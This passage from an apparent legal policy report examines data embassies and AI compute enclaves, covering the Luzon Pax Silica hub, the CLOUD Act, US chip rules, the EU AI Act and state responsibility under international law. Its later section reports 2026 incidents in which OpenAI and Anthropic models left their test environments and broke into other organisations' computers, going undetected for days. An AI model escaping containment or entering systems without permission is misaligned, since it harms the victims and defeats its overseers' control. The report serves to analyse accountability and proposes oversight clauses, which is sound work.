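The US State Department announced the zone on 16 April, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, US to build 1,619-hectare 'economic security zone' in Luzon* (2026). The zone is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals with less reliance on China. RANE's *Washington and Manila to Launch Strategic Manufacturing Push in Luzon* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, described a hub that the United States would administer. Beltran wrote in *Can a US-governed ‘Pax Silica’ hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?* that the hub would reportedly operate under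 US common law.

The Straits Times' *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub* (2026) reports that Philippine officials on 18 May denied reports that the hub would have American law and diplomatic immunity. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which strongly opposes the project, reported that Joshua Bingcang, head of the state corporation overseeing the site, confirmed that Washington had asked for these terms. The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines* also reports that the Philippines refused the request for immunity. The early accounts seem to have presented an American proposal as an agreement.

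By August the two governments had agreed that the zone would have no extraterritoriality or diplomatic immunity, according to Pacific Forum's *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US-Philippine alliance* (2026). The United States got two rent-free years for planning and early development. Philippine law and courts govern the country's ordinary economic zones, but Pacific Forum's comparison does not specify which courts would hear disputes in this one.

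The American government's public description of the zone was more modest than the reported request. The State Department said the Philippines would designate the zone and called it "the first of its kind", according to *US, PH eye Luzon 'economic security zone'* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who praised G42's tracking system, visited in May with more than a dozen American companies and said the project was moving "very, very quickly".

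The zone is mainly for manufacturing. The plan is to make high-end components for AI data centres, according to an Agence France-Presse report cited in *The bill for Manila’s Pax Silica ‘development’ is far from settled* (Liu, 2026), an opinion article in China's state-run Global Times. The Next Web calls the project an AI hub, but the reported plans do not include a frontier AI cluster. The dispute therefore shows how a host responded to a request for broad immunity, but it does not directly test whether the host would grant it for AI computing.

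The project was still being planned as of the latest reports. As of June, the two governments had not signed the agreement on how the zone would operate, according to the World Socialist Web Site. Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) still called it "proposed" in August, and Liu, who opposes the project, wrote in September that the promised investment had not yet appeared.

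Analysts told Radio Free Asia that the hub would symbolically return the United States to the site of its largest former overseas bases. That history probably made immunity harder for the Philippine government to accept. About 1,000 Aeta, an indigenous people, live within the project area and could lose their homes. Under the terms the United States requested, they might have struggled to bring a claim against the zone's American administrators in a Philippine court.

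## Which laws still reach the servers in each case

The arrangements for computing abroad differ most in whom they protect and in how easily the host can end the protection.

| Arrangement | Legal instrument | Who has protection | Computing as well as data? | Main exceptions | How it ends | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg with Estonia and Monaco | Treaty | The guest government only | Equipment for storage; AI training doubtful | Entry in a fire or similar emergency | 24 months' notice (Estonia) | Yes |
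| Bahrain's 2018 law | Host statute | Foreign public bodies and companies that rent from a public cloud provider | Results of computing, but not the machines | Bahrain keeps its powers over buildings and hardware | 120 days after the cabinet removes a state or data centre | Approved states, but no publicly known foreign user |
| Saudi private hub | Draft statute and treaty | A foreign government and its staff | Yes | Entry in a fire or national emergency; cancellation for national security | Probably a period set by the treaty | No |
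| Saudi extended hub | Draft statute, treaty and operator's agreement | A foreign operator | Probably | Entry rules unclear; cancellation for national security | Probably a period set by the treaty | No |
| Saudi virtual hub | Draft statute | Foreign customers of a Saudi provider | Data yes; training run unclear | Saudi action against "harmful" content; cancellation for national security | 120 days | No |
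| G42's "Digital Embassies" | Agreements between governments, plus software controls | Client governments | Yes | Depends on each agreement | Depends on each agreement | No client named at launch |
| India's plans | Proposed treaties | Foreign governments | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| UAE–US AI Campus | Export rules, contracts and assurances | Nobody has a published immunity | No special status for either | Ordinary UAE law applies | Washington can change its rules at any time | First buildings complete |

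Luxembourg's treaties are the only form of data embassy here with known users, and they protect the least, covering only a government's own data on its own machines. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia offer more to a wider group, but their cabinets can withdraw it. This difference probably reflects the risk to the host, which is small when it promises two years' notice to an ally's land registry and much larger when it promises the same to a foreign company's AI cluster.

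A frontier developer would want Luxembourg's protection for the room and Bahrain's for the content, and only a Saudi extended hub might provide both.

The host makes all these promises, and they leave other states' laws in place. Suppose a Spanish bank rents chips from AWS in Bahrain to train a fraud-detection model. Spain is an approved state, so if Bahrain has also approved the data centre, the bank's files fall under Spain's exclusive jurisdiction. But American law still applies to AWS and its chips, and EU law applies to the bank.

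### The CLOUD Act

The US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for the emails, which Microsoft challenged. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that such warrants did not reach data abroad. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the act in March 2018.

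The act's central provision, in GovInfo's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, covers companies that carry electronic communications or rent out storage and computing. They must preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. AWS might therefore have to produce the Spanish bank's files even if they had never left Bahrain.

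Officials using the provision must still follow the procedures in the older law. In practice, they need a judge's warrant to get the contents of files, which requires probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime. An agency that only wanted to study a foreign model could not lawfully get it this way. Records about a customer, such as login times and payments, are often easier to obtain. The act gives no power to stop a training run, because it only requires providers to preserve and disclose data.

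A trained model held by a cloud provider probably falls within the law. The disclosure rules published on GovInfo mention material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sends, which is similar to the phrase "computational results" in Bahrain's statute. A provider could still argue that model weights are not a communication.

A developer that runs a cluster only for its own use is not a cloud provider, so the act may not apply to it. This makes little difference to an American developer such as OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, because US courts can use ordinary subpoenas to make companies under their jurisdiction produce documents held abroad.

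The act gives providers one specific ground for challenging an order. Within 14 days, a provider can ask the court to cancel or change the order if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and that complying would create a material risk of breaking a "qualifying" foreign government's law. A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the act. The first two agreements were with the United Kingdom and Australia. The court then weighs factors such as each country's interests, the customer's ties to the United States and the penalties the provider might face.

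If the foreign government has no such agreement, the provider can still appeal to comity, the principle that courts should respect other states' laws. AWS would have a serious argument in the Spanish case, because EU data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data on a foreign court's order alone. However, a US judge could find that the laws conflict and still enforce the order.

The bank might never learn of the American order, because a US court can forbid a provider to tell its customer. Bahrain might not learn of it either. Bahraini law requires providers to report foreign orders to the Attorney General, but in the English version published by Bahrain's Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, this duty covers only orders based on jurisdiction under that law. Only Spain has such jurisdiction over the bank's files, so the duty would not apply to an American order.

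Estonia's site in Luxembourg is much harder for an American court to reach, because a company that sold Estonia servers does not possess the files on them. The live services that Estonia is building on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds are easier for an American court to reach.

### Encryption with the guest's own keys

An American order still applies to encrypted data, but encryption can leave the provider with nothing useful to hand over. If the Spanish bank encrypts its files before uploading them and keeps the keys in Spain, AWS can produce only scrambled data. The CLOUD Act does not itself require a provider to be able to decrypt what it stores.

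The encryption keys have to be outside the provider's control. Cloud companies commonly offer to manage keys for their customers, but a court could order an American company to use a key that it holds. A guest that manages its own keys risks losing them. If an invader destroyed a government's only set, nobody could read its backup abroad. A government could keep spare keys in its embassies, where the Vienna Convention would protect them.

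The bank would also need confidential computing to protect data in use. Even then, AWS would know how many chips the bank had rented and for how long, which is enough to estimate the size of a training run. A regulator looking for a dangerous project might find these records more useful than the files, and a government training a secret military model would want to hide them. Encryption also cannot prevent a provider from closing the account.

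### American chip rules

US export rules still apply to advanced chips abroad, including those at the Abu Dhabi campus. They also cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology, such as processors from Taiwan.

The rules also depend on who the chips are for. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to another country. But a Chinese company could try to rent the same computing power over the internet from a foreign data centre.

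The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre worldwide if the sender knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Officials consider each application separately. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

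According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. A frontier cluster may contain tens of thousands of chips, so an operator could exceed the limit by renting a small part of the site to a Chinese customer. Splitting the work among several sites may not avoid the limit, because data centres that work as one system are counted together.

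The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre begins to serve such a customer above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that were already doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

If Saudi Arabia enacted its draft law and approved China as a foreign state for virtual hubs, a Chinese developer could rent thousands of advanced American chips from a Saudi provider, and Saudi law would place the developer's data under Chinese jurisdiction. The provider would still need an American licence. If it went ahead without one, Washington could refuse it more chips. The bureau also warns that it may act against countries that tolerate evasion by restricting their imports or lowering their status in the export system.

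The new checks could conflict with the secrecy of an enclave. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly. Even though Saudi Arabia had agreed not to check who was using the machines in a private hub, the company supplying them might have to ask a foreign government for that information.

The rule may also lead guest states to use American operators. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter files reports. Malaysia, which promoted itself as a host at Davos, could therefore equip a digital embassy more easily through an American operator than a local one. The CLOUD Act would then cover the provider holding the guest's data.

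The November rule controls machines and access to them but does little to restrict copying a finished model. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removed the export category for model weights, which could have required a licence to copy certain weights to a foreign server.

The repeal leaves it unclear whether some UAE companies still need a licence, as the law firm Covington had warned it might. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. The 2023 text exempted countries in group A:5, which the UAE joined in July 2026. If the restored text includes that exemption, some UAE companies outside the July list may now need a licence only if they serve Chinese customers. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still clarify or change the rule.

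### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models according to where companies offer them. Under Article 2, it applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Such models, which include large language models, can perform many different tasks. If a Japanese developer trained one in a Saudi hub under Japanese law, the act would apply once the developer offered it to customers in Paris.

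The developer would have to document the model, publish a summary of its training material and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the act's preamble, that policy should meet EU standards wherever the training took place. Developers outside the EU must generally also appoint a representative inside it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that frontier models commonly exceed. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. EU law can therefore affect how a company guards a data centre in Riyadh, even though EU inspectors have no right to enter it.

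The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to a model, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refused to cooperate might lose its European customers even if its enclave kept it safe.

This power is weaker before release. The act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, and AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that planned to keep a model out of the EU could train it without these duties. If the model is intended for the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the systemic risk threshold, which the company may learn during training. Notification does not give the Commission a right to approve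 the training run.

Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, sees a Saudi hub as a way to apply the AI Act and EU data laws abroad without a complex procedure. That could suit a European company that wants cheap electricity and familiar rules. An American developer whose hub operated under US law would still be subject to the AI Act if it sold its model in Europe.

### How many foreign data centres have American operators

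The operator's nationality matters in far more places than the proposed digital embassies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often another state might have legal power over the operator. The researchers searched 193 countries, found projects in 123, and finished collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

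The researchers first asked the AI search tool Perplexity a standard question about each country's "sovereign compute projects". They then used news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed every entry by hand. The projects, some of them only planned, represented about $360 billion of investment. Because few projects had published chip counts, the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

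| | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company as operator | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| US company in any role | 27% | 68% | 41% | 93% |
| Chinese company as operator | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic operator, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies were involved in a minority of projects, including as owners, funders, hardware suppliers or operators, but these projects tended to be the most expensive. Every AI project for which chip information was available used some chips designed in the United States, so a host could hire a local operator and still depend on American export policy.

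The largest uncertainty is the 36% of investment with no identified operator. The American share of all investment could range from 48%, if none of that portion had an American operator, to 84%, if all of it did. American companies accounted for about 75% of investment with a known operator.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States might have a legal claim over 76% of the world's computing capacity. They take an outside estimate that 54% is in the United States and add 48% of the remainder. This figure is less certain than the others because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, which belong to the largest cloud companies, and may not hold for smaller sites or state supercomputers. The researchers also acknowledge that Chinese projects are under-reported, so the American share may be too high.

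The starting question probably also skewed the sample towards projects that governments or companies advertised as sovereign. Some planned sites may never open, and 12% of the projects had already reported a setback such as a delay or cancellation. The data predates the Abu Dhabi campus and Saudi Arabia's draft hub law.

A government with a legal claim over an operator cannot always get the data. The study counts companies that run buildings as well as those that provide cloud services. A building operator such as Equinix can cut power to a customer's racks but often cannot read the files on them, so a CLOUD Act order might produce little data. The 48% figure is therefore a better guide to where the US government could pressure an operator than to where it could obtain a model.

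The results still suggest that the choice of host country has less effect on which laws reach the servers than governments may expect. According to Richardson and colleagues, China also has laws that require its companies to answer government requests for data stored abroad, so replacing an American operator with a Chinese one would still leave the data open to requests from a foreign government. India might offer an alternative to both, since the study found more than $10 billion of projects there with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, though some of them may have one that the researchers could not find.

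### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

Nighat argues that data embassies risk becoming "sovereignty washing", a legal promise that hides a government's dependence on foreign technology. Saudi Arabia, for example, is pursuing its plans through deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. Nighat compares this with "sovereignty-as-a-service", Grohmann and Costa Barbosa's (2025) term for large technology companies selling independence as a product on infrastructure they own.

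Nighat also doubts that other countries can easily copy Estonia. Estonia had spent decades building its digital administration, and EU law supported both sides of its treaty with Luxembourg. Many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America have neither advantage. Nighat worries most that a data embassy will work just well enough for governments to stop asking who controls the chips and the cloud.

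The study of 775 projects supports this criticism for AI, because American companies had a role in 93% of the AI investment. The criticism fits Estonia less well, because Estonia chose to keep control of the technology it bought. Euronews reported that Estonia tested Microsoft's public cloud in 2014 and found that it gave the government too little control. Estonia then put its own equipment in Luxembourg, where hosting cost it €200,000 to €300,000 a year as of 2019.

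Supporters of digital embassies can reply that a government does not need complete independence from the start, because it can add legal protection and technical control gradually. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* describes a framework that covers both technical safeguards and legal terms. A treaty could keep the host country's police out, and encryption keys held by the guest government would limit what a provider could disclose. If the guest government owned the machines and employed the staff, a cloud company could not suspend its account.

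These layers can give a backup a good deal of independence, because old servers can store a land registry for years and a government can keep spare parts. They give a frontier AI cluster much less, because almost no government can replace its supplier of advanced chips, and a developer that cannot buy new ones will fall behind its competitors. A guest could stockpile chips, but they would cost far more than Estonia's annual bill and would soon be out of date.

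Nighat's label fits best when a provider offers only the legal layer and calls it full sovereignty. A government can test such an offer by asking who holds the encryption keys, who can suspend the service and who must approve the next shipment of chips.

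## Who would answer for a dangerous AI project in an enclave

In 2026 AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic left the environments where their developers were testing them and broke into other organisations' computers. If this happened in an enclave, the victims' government would want to know which state should have prevented it. The host state, the guest state and the operator's home state might each have some authority over the site, and each might claim that another was responsible.

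### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on machines that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet and on 11 July began running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI notified the company on 21 July.

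Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know of the breach for a week. In late May, an internal team had already noticed a model reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, and that Meta has since disclosed similar incidents.

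Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the first in April. Anthropic discovered the incidents on 23 and 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The tests ran in an environment belonging to an outside partner, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet.

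Nobody at either company ordered the break-ins. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, The Record reported. This makes the incidents a hard case for international law, which has clearer rules for attacks a government orders than for accidents it fails to prevent.

In October, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations might open that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had hit any organisations in the EU. Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents,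 because they happened during testing and the act exempts research. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment.

### When a company's act counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted its articles on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Under them, a company's conduct does not count as a state's merely because the company has that state's nationality.

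Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts, police and armed forces. If A's defence ministry trained a model in an enclave, the ministry's conduct would be attributed to A, even if its staff had disobeyed orders, under Article 7. The International Law Commission adds that an organ's conduct is attributed to the state whether or not it is commercial. A ministry that rented chips like any other customer might therefore lose its immunity from a lawsuit while A remained responsible for what the ministry did.

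Article 5 makes a state responsible for the conduct of companies that exercise public powers under its law, but only while they are using those powers. In the commentary's example, a railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses them, but not when it sells tickets. Training a commercial model is closer to selling tickets. If the guest state authorised a site's private guards to detain intruders, it would be responsible for the detentions but not for the training run.

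State ownership is not decisive either. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, but that alone would not make G42's conduct the UAE's. The UAE would answer for conduct that the adviser ordered in an official capacity, because under Article 8 a state is responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák, writing about cyber operations, reads instructions, direction and control as three separate tests, so a victim would need to meet only one.

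Even so, the control test is demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by Nicaraguan rebels it had financed and trained, because it had not effectively controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. Granting a licence or an export permit involves far less control than financing and training rebels. An instruction to train a model is also not an instruction to break into anything, and the International Law Commission comments that a state giving lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that people will carry them out unlawfully. Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", and a model is neither, so the victim would have to show what people did, such as running the model with poor containment.

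Article 11 covers a state that acknowledges and adopts someone else's conduct as its own. If A's intelligence service took the files that a model had stolen and A defended the theft as its own operation, A could become responsible for it. A minister's praise for the model's abilities would not be enough to make A responsible.

In most accidents, then, the break-in would not be an act of any state. The International Law Commission recognizes that a state may accept more responsibility through a "specific undertaking or guarantee", which a treaty could contain. A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. The United Nations edition of the articles gives the example of a crowd that seizes an embassy. The host state is responsible for failing to protect the embassy or regain control of it, though not for the crowd's conduct.

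### The duty to prevent harm

The leading case on this duty is the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, and it rejected as unproven the British claim that Albania had arranged the minelaying with Yugoslavia. But in 1949 it held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court wrote that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights (IILJ, *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania*, 2016).

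Control of the territory did not by itself make Albania responsible. But a state's exclusive control can make it impossible for a victim to obtain direct proof, so the court let Britain rely on inference. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, close to a coast that Albania was watching carefully. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines as evidence before anyone removed them. The court unanimously held that this sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. A state whose agents hacked an enclave to copy its logs could face a similar objection.

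The word "knowingly" is a problem for victims of an AI accident. If OpenAI did not know for a week what its own models were doing, a government with no access to the machines could say it knew even less. However, knowledge of a general risk is easier to prove after 2026. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world, so a government hosting such tests would now struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

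The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) set out duties that apply before any harm occurs. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, including a small chance of a disaster. The state of origin must require prior authorisation, have the risk assessed, notify any state the activity might affect, and warn those states at once in an emergency. It must exercise due diligence, which means making a serious effort to prevent harm but not guaranteeing success. The articles are not a treaty, and states have accepted some of the duties, such as assessing risks, more widely than others.

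They also fit a computer intrusion imperfectly, because they cover only harm through "physical consequences". They would probably cover a model that stopped a city's water pumps, but might not cover one that copied a company's files. The definition is wider for the victim state, since it includes harm in "other places under the jurisdiction or control" of that state, as the Institut de Droit International (2023) notes. This might cover the state's servers abroad.

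A state of origin is one where the activity takes place, or which otherwise has "jurisdiction or control" over it. Both the host and the guest of an enclave could fit this definition. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) gives priority to territory when several states have competing jurisdiction, which points to the host. But it makes an exception where international law requires a state to yield jurisdiction on its own territory. For example, if a foreign ship causes harm while exercising its right of passage through coastal waters, the duty of prevention falls on the state whose flag it flies. A host could argue that the same exception applies to an enclave.

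### A break-in from an enclave

Suppose a company from state A, the guest state, trains a frontier model in an enclave in state H. The two states have a treaty like Estonia's with Luxembourg, except that it also covers private companies. A's law governs the training run, and H's officials may not enter without A's consent. During a test, the model breaks into the computers of a water company in state C. On the third day, the pumps in one city stop. The developer discovers what has happened on the eighth day, which is about how long OpenAI took.

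A was the state best placed to inspect beforehand. It could have examined the developer's safety plans at headquarters and, if the treaty allowed it, sent inspectors to the site. The inspectors' work would have counted as A's conduct even in H. The International Law Commission gives the example of Swiss officers who exercised Switzerland's authority in Liechtenstein by enforcing Swiss immigration rules there with Liechtenstein's consent. H could have asked to join an inspection, but A could have refused. C probably did not know about the training run.

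The developer can stop the run within minutes once it knows of the problem. A can order it to, and can punish directors at home who refuse. But if staff on site disobey or have lost control of the machines, A has no police in H and cannot switch off the electricity. H can send police and cut the power, and on the third day C's government is asking it to do so. Cutting the power might break H's promise to keep the premises working. H might instead rely on an emergency exception. The *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* presumes consent to enter when an emergency could endanger "safety", but does not specify whose. H could argue that a city without water is reason enough, while A could reply that the mention of fire shows the drafters meant dangers inside the building.

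H also has a duty to C under general international law, and its treaty with A is no defence because C never agreed to it. H could therefore have to choose between breaking its promise to A and breaching its duty to C.

Most of the evidence is inside the enclave, where the logs are inviolable. H's police can question employees who live in H and obtain records from the local internet provider, but they need A's help to get the rest. A can demand the logs from the developer, but A may be slow to share them if they show that its own regulator missed something. Whoever holds the records can also limit what an inquiry covers. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face incident independently, but asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July.

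C could bring a claim against either state. It would argue that A had authority over both the developer and the enclave but failed to supervise them, and that H allowed a dangerous activity on its territory and did nothing for days. A would reply that territory takes priority and that only H could have shut the project down. H would compare the enclave to a foreign ship, which is the weaker defence. A coastal state must let foreign ships pass under a rule that binds all states, including C, whereas H chose to admit the developer and could have negotiated a right to intervene.

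C might therefore have a good claim against both A and H but no court to hear it. The court could decide the Corfu Channel case because Britain and Albania had agreed to let it. If A and H have not accepted the jurisdiction of any court that could hear C's claim, C can only protest, negotiate or retaliate.

C's position changes if H has a host statute like Bahrain's, or if the site has no special status and A's influence comes from export permissions, as at the Abu Dhabi campus.

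| | Treaty enclave | Host statute | Site under export permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection beforehand | A; H only with A's consent | H can inspect the building and the provider; A can demand the developer's data | H under its ordinary law; A through conditions on the chips |
| Stopping the run | The developer or A; H might breach the treaty | The developer, A or H | The developer, A or H |
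| Gathering evidence | A, unless it agrees to share | A for the developer's data; H for the provider's records | H on site; A at headquarters |
| C's clearest claim | Against A, with H also exposed | Against H | Against H |
| Likely excuse | H could not enter; A had no police there | H could not read the data; A never agreed to supervise | H lacked expertise; A checked only who used the chips |

Under a host statute like Bahrain's, the developer would be a customer of a local cloud company. H could switch off the machines without breaking a promise to A, and A would not have promised to supervise the developer. C could still argue that A had authority over its own company and did not use it.

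At a site under export permissions, H has the fewest legal excuses, because its officials are free to enter the building. But officials who can enter may still be unable to tell a safe training run from a dangerous one. A's checks on who uses the chips might also miss the danger, because a training run by an approved company could pass them all until the pumps stopped.

### When the guest state is not A

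Responsibility for the same accident is harder to assign if H's treaty is with a third state, G. For example, G might have invited the developer from A to run the enclave under G's law.

G would have the right to inspect, but it might have no police in H, no office near the developer's headquarters and few people who understand frontier models. Its order to stop the run would be valid, but A could act faster by pressuring the developer's directors. If A wanted the run to continue, perhaps because the model was valuable to its army, the developer might obey A. H would still control the electricity. The logs in the enclave would be under G's law, while the engineers who wrote the safety plan and the copies of the logs at headquarters would be in A.

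C could now pursue three governments. Its claim against G would rest on the authority that G accepted in the treaty, and its claim against H on territory. The claim against A is the least certain, because lawyers disagree about how far a state must supervise its companies' activities abroad. The articles on state responsibility allow C to pursue every state responsible for the same wrongful act, provided it does not recover more than it lost.

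Saudi Arabia's draft law requires the guest state of an extended hub to give a guarantee, which would be a specific undertaking of the kind the International Law Commission has in mind. But G would owe that guarantee to Saudi Arabia, and C could not enforce it unless the agreement gave C that right.

A small state could also use this arrangement to sell its status as a guest to AI developers and leave their projects unsupervised. Something similar happens in shipping, where owners often register vessels in states that charge low fees and enforce few rules.

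### Whether an enclave makes responsibility clearer

Supporters of enclaves can argue that shared authority is already a problem at ordinary sites, and that a treaty could solve it. When two states can both regulate a training run, each may assume the other is doing so. If a treaty makes A alone responsible, A's regulator knows it will answer for any failure, and C knows where to complain. A may also be the better supervisor, since it has probably dealt with the developer for years, while a small host may have no experience with frontier models.

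Space law offers a precedent. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for their private companies' activities in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. A 1972 convention also makes states liable for damage on the ground even when they are not at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. Unlike C under the general rules, a victim under space law does not have to show that a company acted on a government's instructions.

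One argument against enclaves is that embassy-like status keeps out the nearest police and inspectors and gives the duty to a government that may be thousands of kilometres away. Due diligence requires only reasonable steps, so H can say that it promised to stay out, and A that it had no officers or power switch in H. A court might reject both excuses years later, but nobody would have stopped the model in the meantime. The Tony Blair Institute warns that hosts with poorly designed agreements could face liabilities "beyond their control", which gives them another reason to deny responsibility early.

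The 2026 incidents support the critics' concern about speed. The first detailed accounts came from the companies, and the European Commission's requests came almost three months after the disclosures, even though it had enforcement powers for part of that time. An enclave would add a border and a second government to this process. But the incidents also weaken the idea that a host with full powers would have done better. Two of Anthropic's victims did not notice intrusions into their own systems, and a police officer walking through the data centre would have seen nothing unusual.

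Naming a responsible state helps only if that state can act and the host can step in when it doesn't. The space treaties work partly because a launch is public and takes place from a site under some government's control, whereas a training run is much easier to hide.

### Clauses that would assign the duties

A supporter can reply that these are faults of a badly drafted treaty. Estonia's agreement limits what Estonia may use its site for, but has no clauses on licensing, inspecting, reporting or stopping a training run, or on compensating third states. Two governments could add these clauses. The wording below could be a starting point, though its time limits are judgements that negotiators would have to test.

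The licensing clause should cover tests and internal use as well as public release, because the 2026 break-ins happened before release.

> The developer shall not start a training run or test listed in the annex until the guest state has licensed it. The guest state shall send the host state its risk assessment 30 days before it decides. If the host state objects on safety grounds, the run shall not start until the two states agree or the safety panel approves it.

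The annex could list runs by how much computing they use and what abilities the model is expected to have. The safety panel would consist of technical experts whom both states had accepted in advance. Without the panel, H could use its right to object to demand money or a copy of the model.

Joint inspection would address H's complaint that it cannot see inside.

> Inspectors from both states may enter together at two hours' notice, read safety logs and test the model on the developer's machines. They shall not copy the model weights. If the guest state's inspectors do not arrive within 12 hours, the host state's inspectors may enter with a member of the safety panel. Each state answers for the conduct of its own inspectors.

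The 12-hour limit matters most when the guest is far away, and it would push the guest to keep inspectors in H permanently. Some risk of theft would remain despite the ban on copying, since an inspector could learn valuable details by watching a test, so A might insist on approving H's inspectors by name.

The notice clause needs to cover ordinary employees. At OpenAI, one team saw early signs in May and a different group responded to the July outage, so a duty to give notice that began only when senior managers were certain would have started too late.

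> The developer shall notify both states within four hours after any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect that a model has left its test environment or entered another computer system without permission. The two states shall warn every state that may be affected within 24 hours, whether or not they have settled who is responsible.

This requirement adds a deadline to the duty to warn from the Corfu Channel case. Anthropic sent its notices three days after it identified all three incidents, and it struggled to reach one of the victims. Governments could help by using their existing channels for cyberattacks. They might receive many false alarms under such a low threshold, but the burden would be modest if the reports are short.

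H would need a right to stop the run that did not depend on a disputed reading of the word "safety".

> Either state may order a halt if it reasonably believes that a model is causing, or is about to cause, serious harm outside the site. The developer shall comply within one hour at every site where it runs the model and shall preserve the logs. If the developer does not comply, the host state may disconnect the site from the network and, if the danger continues, from its power supply. The halt shall end after 72 hours unless both states or the safety panel extends it.

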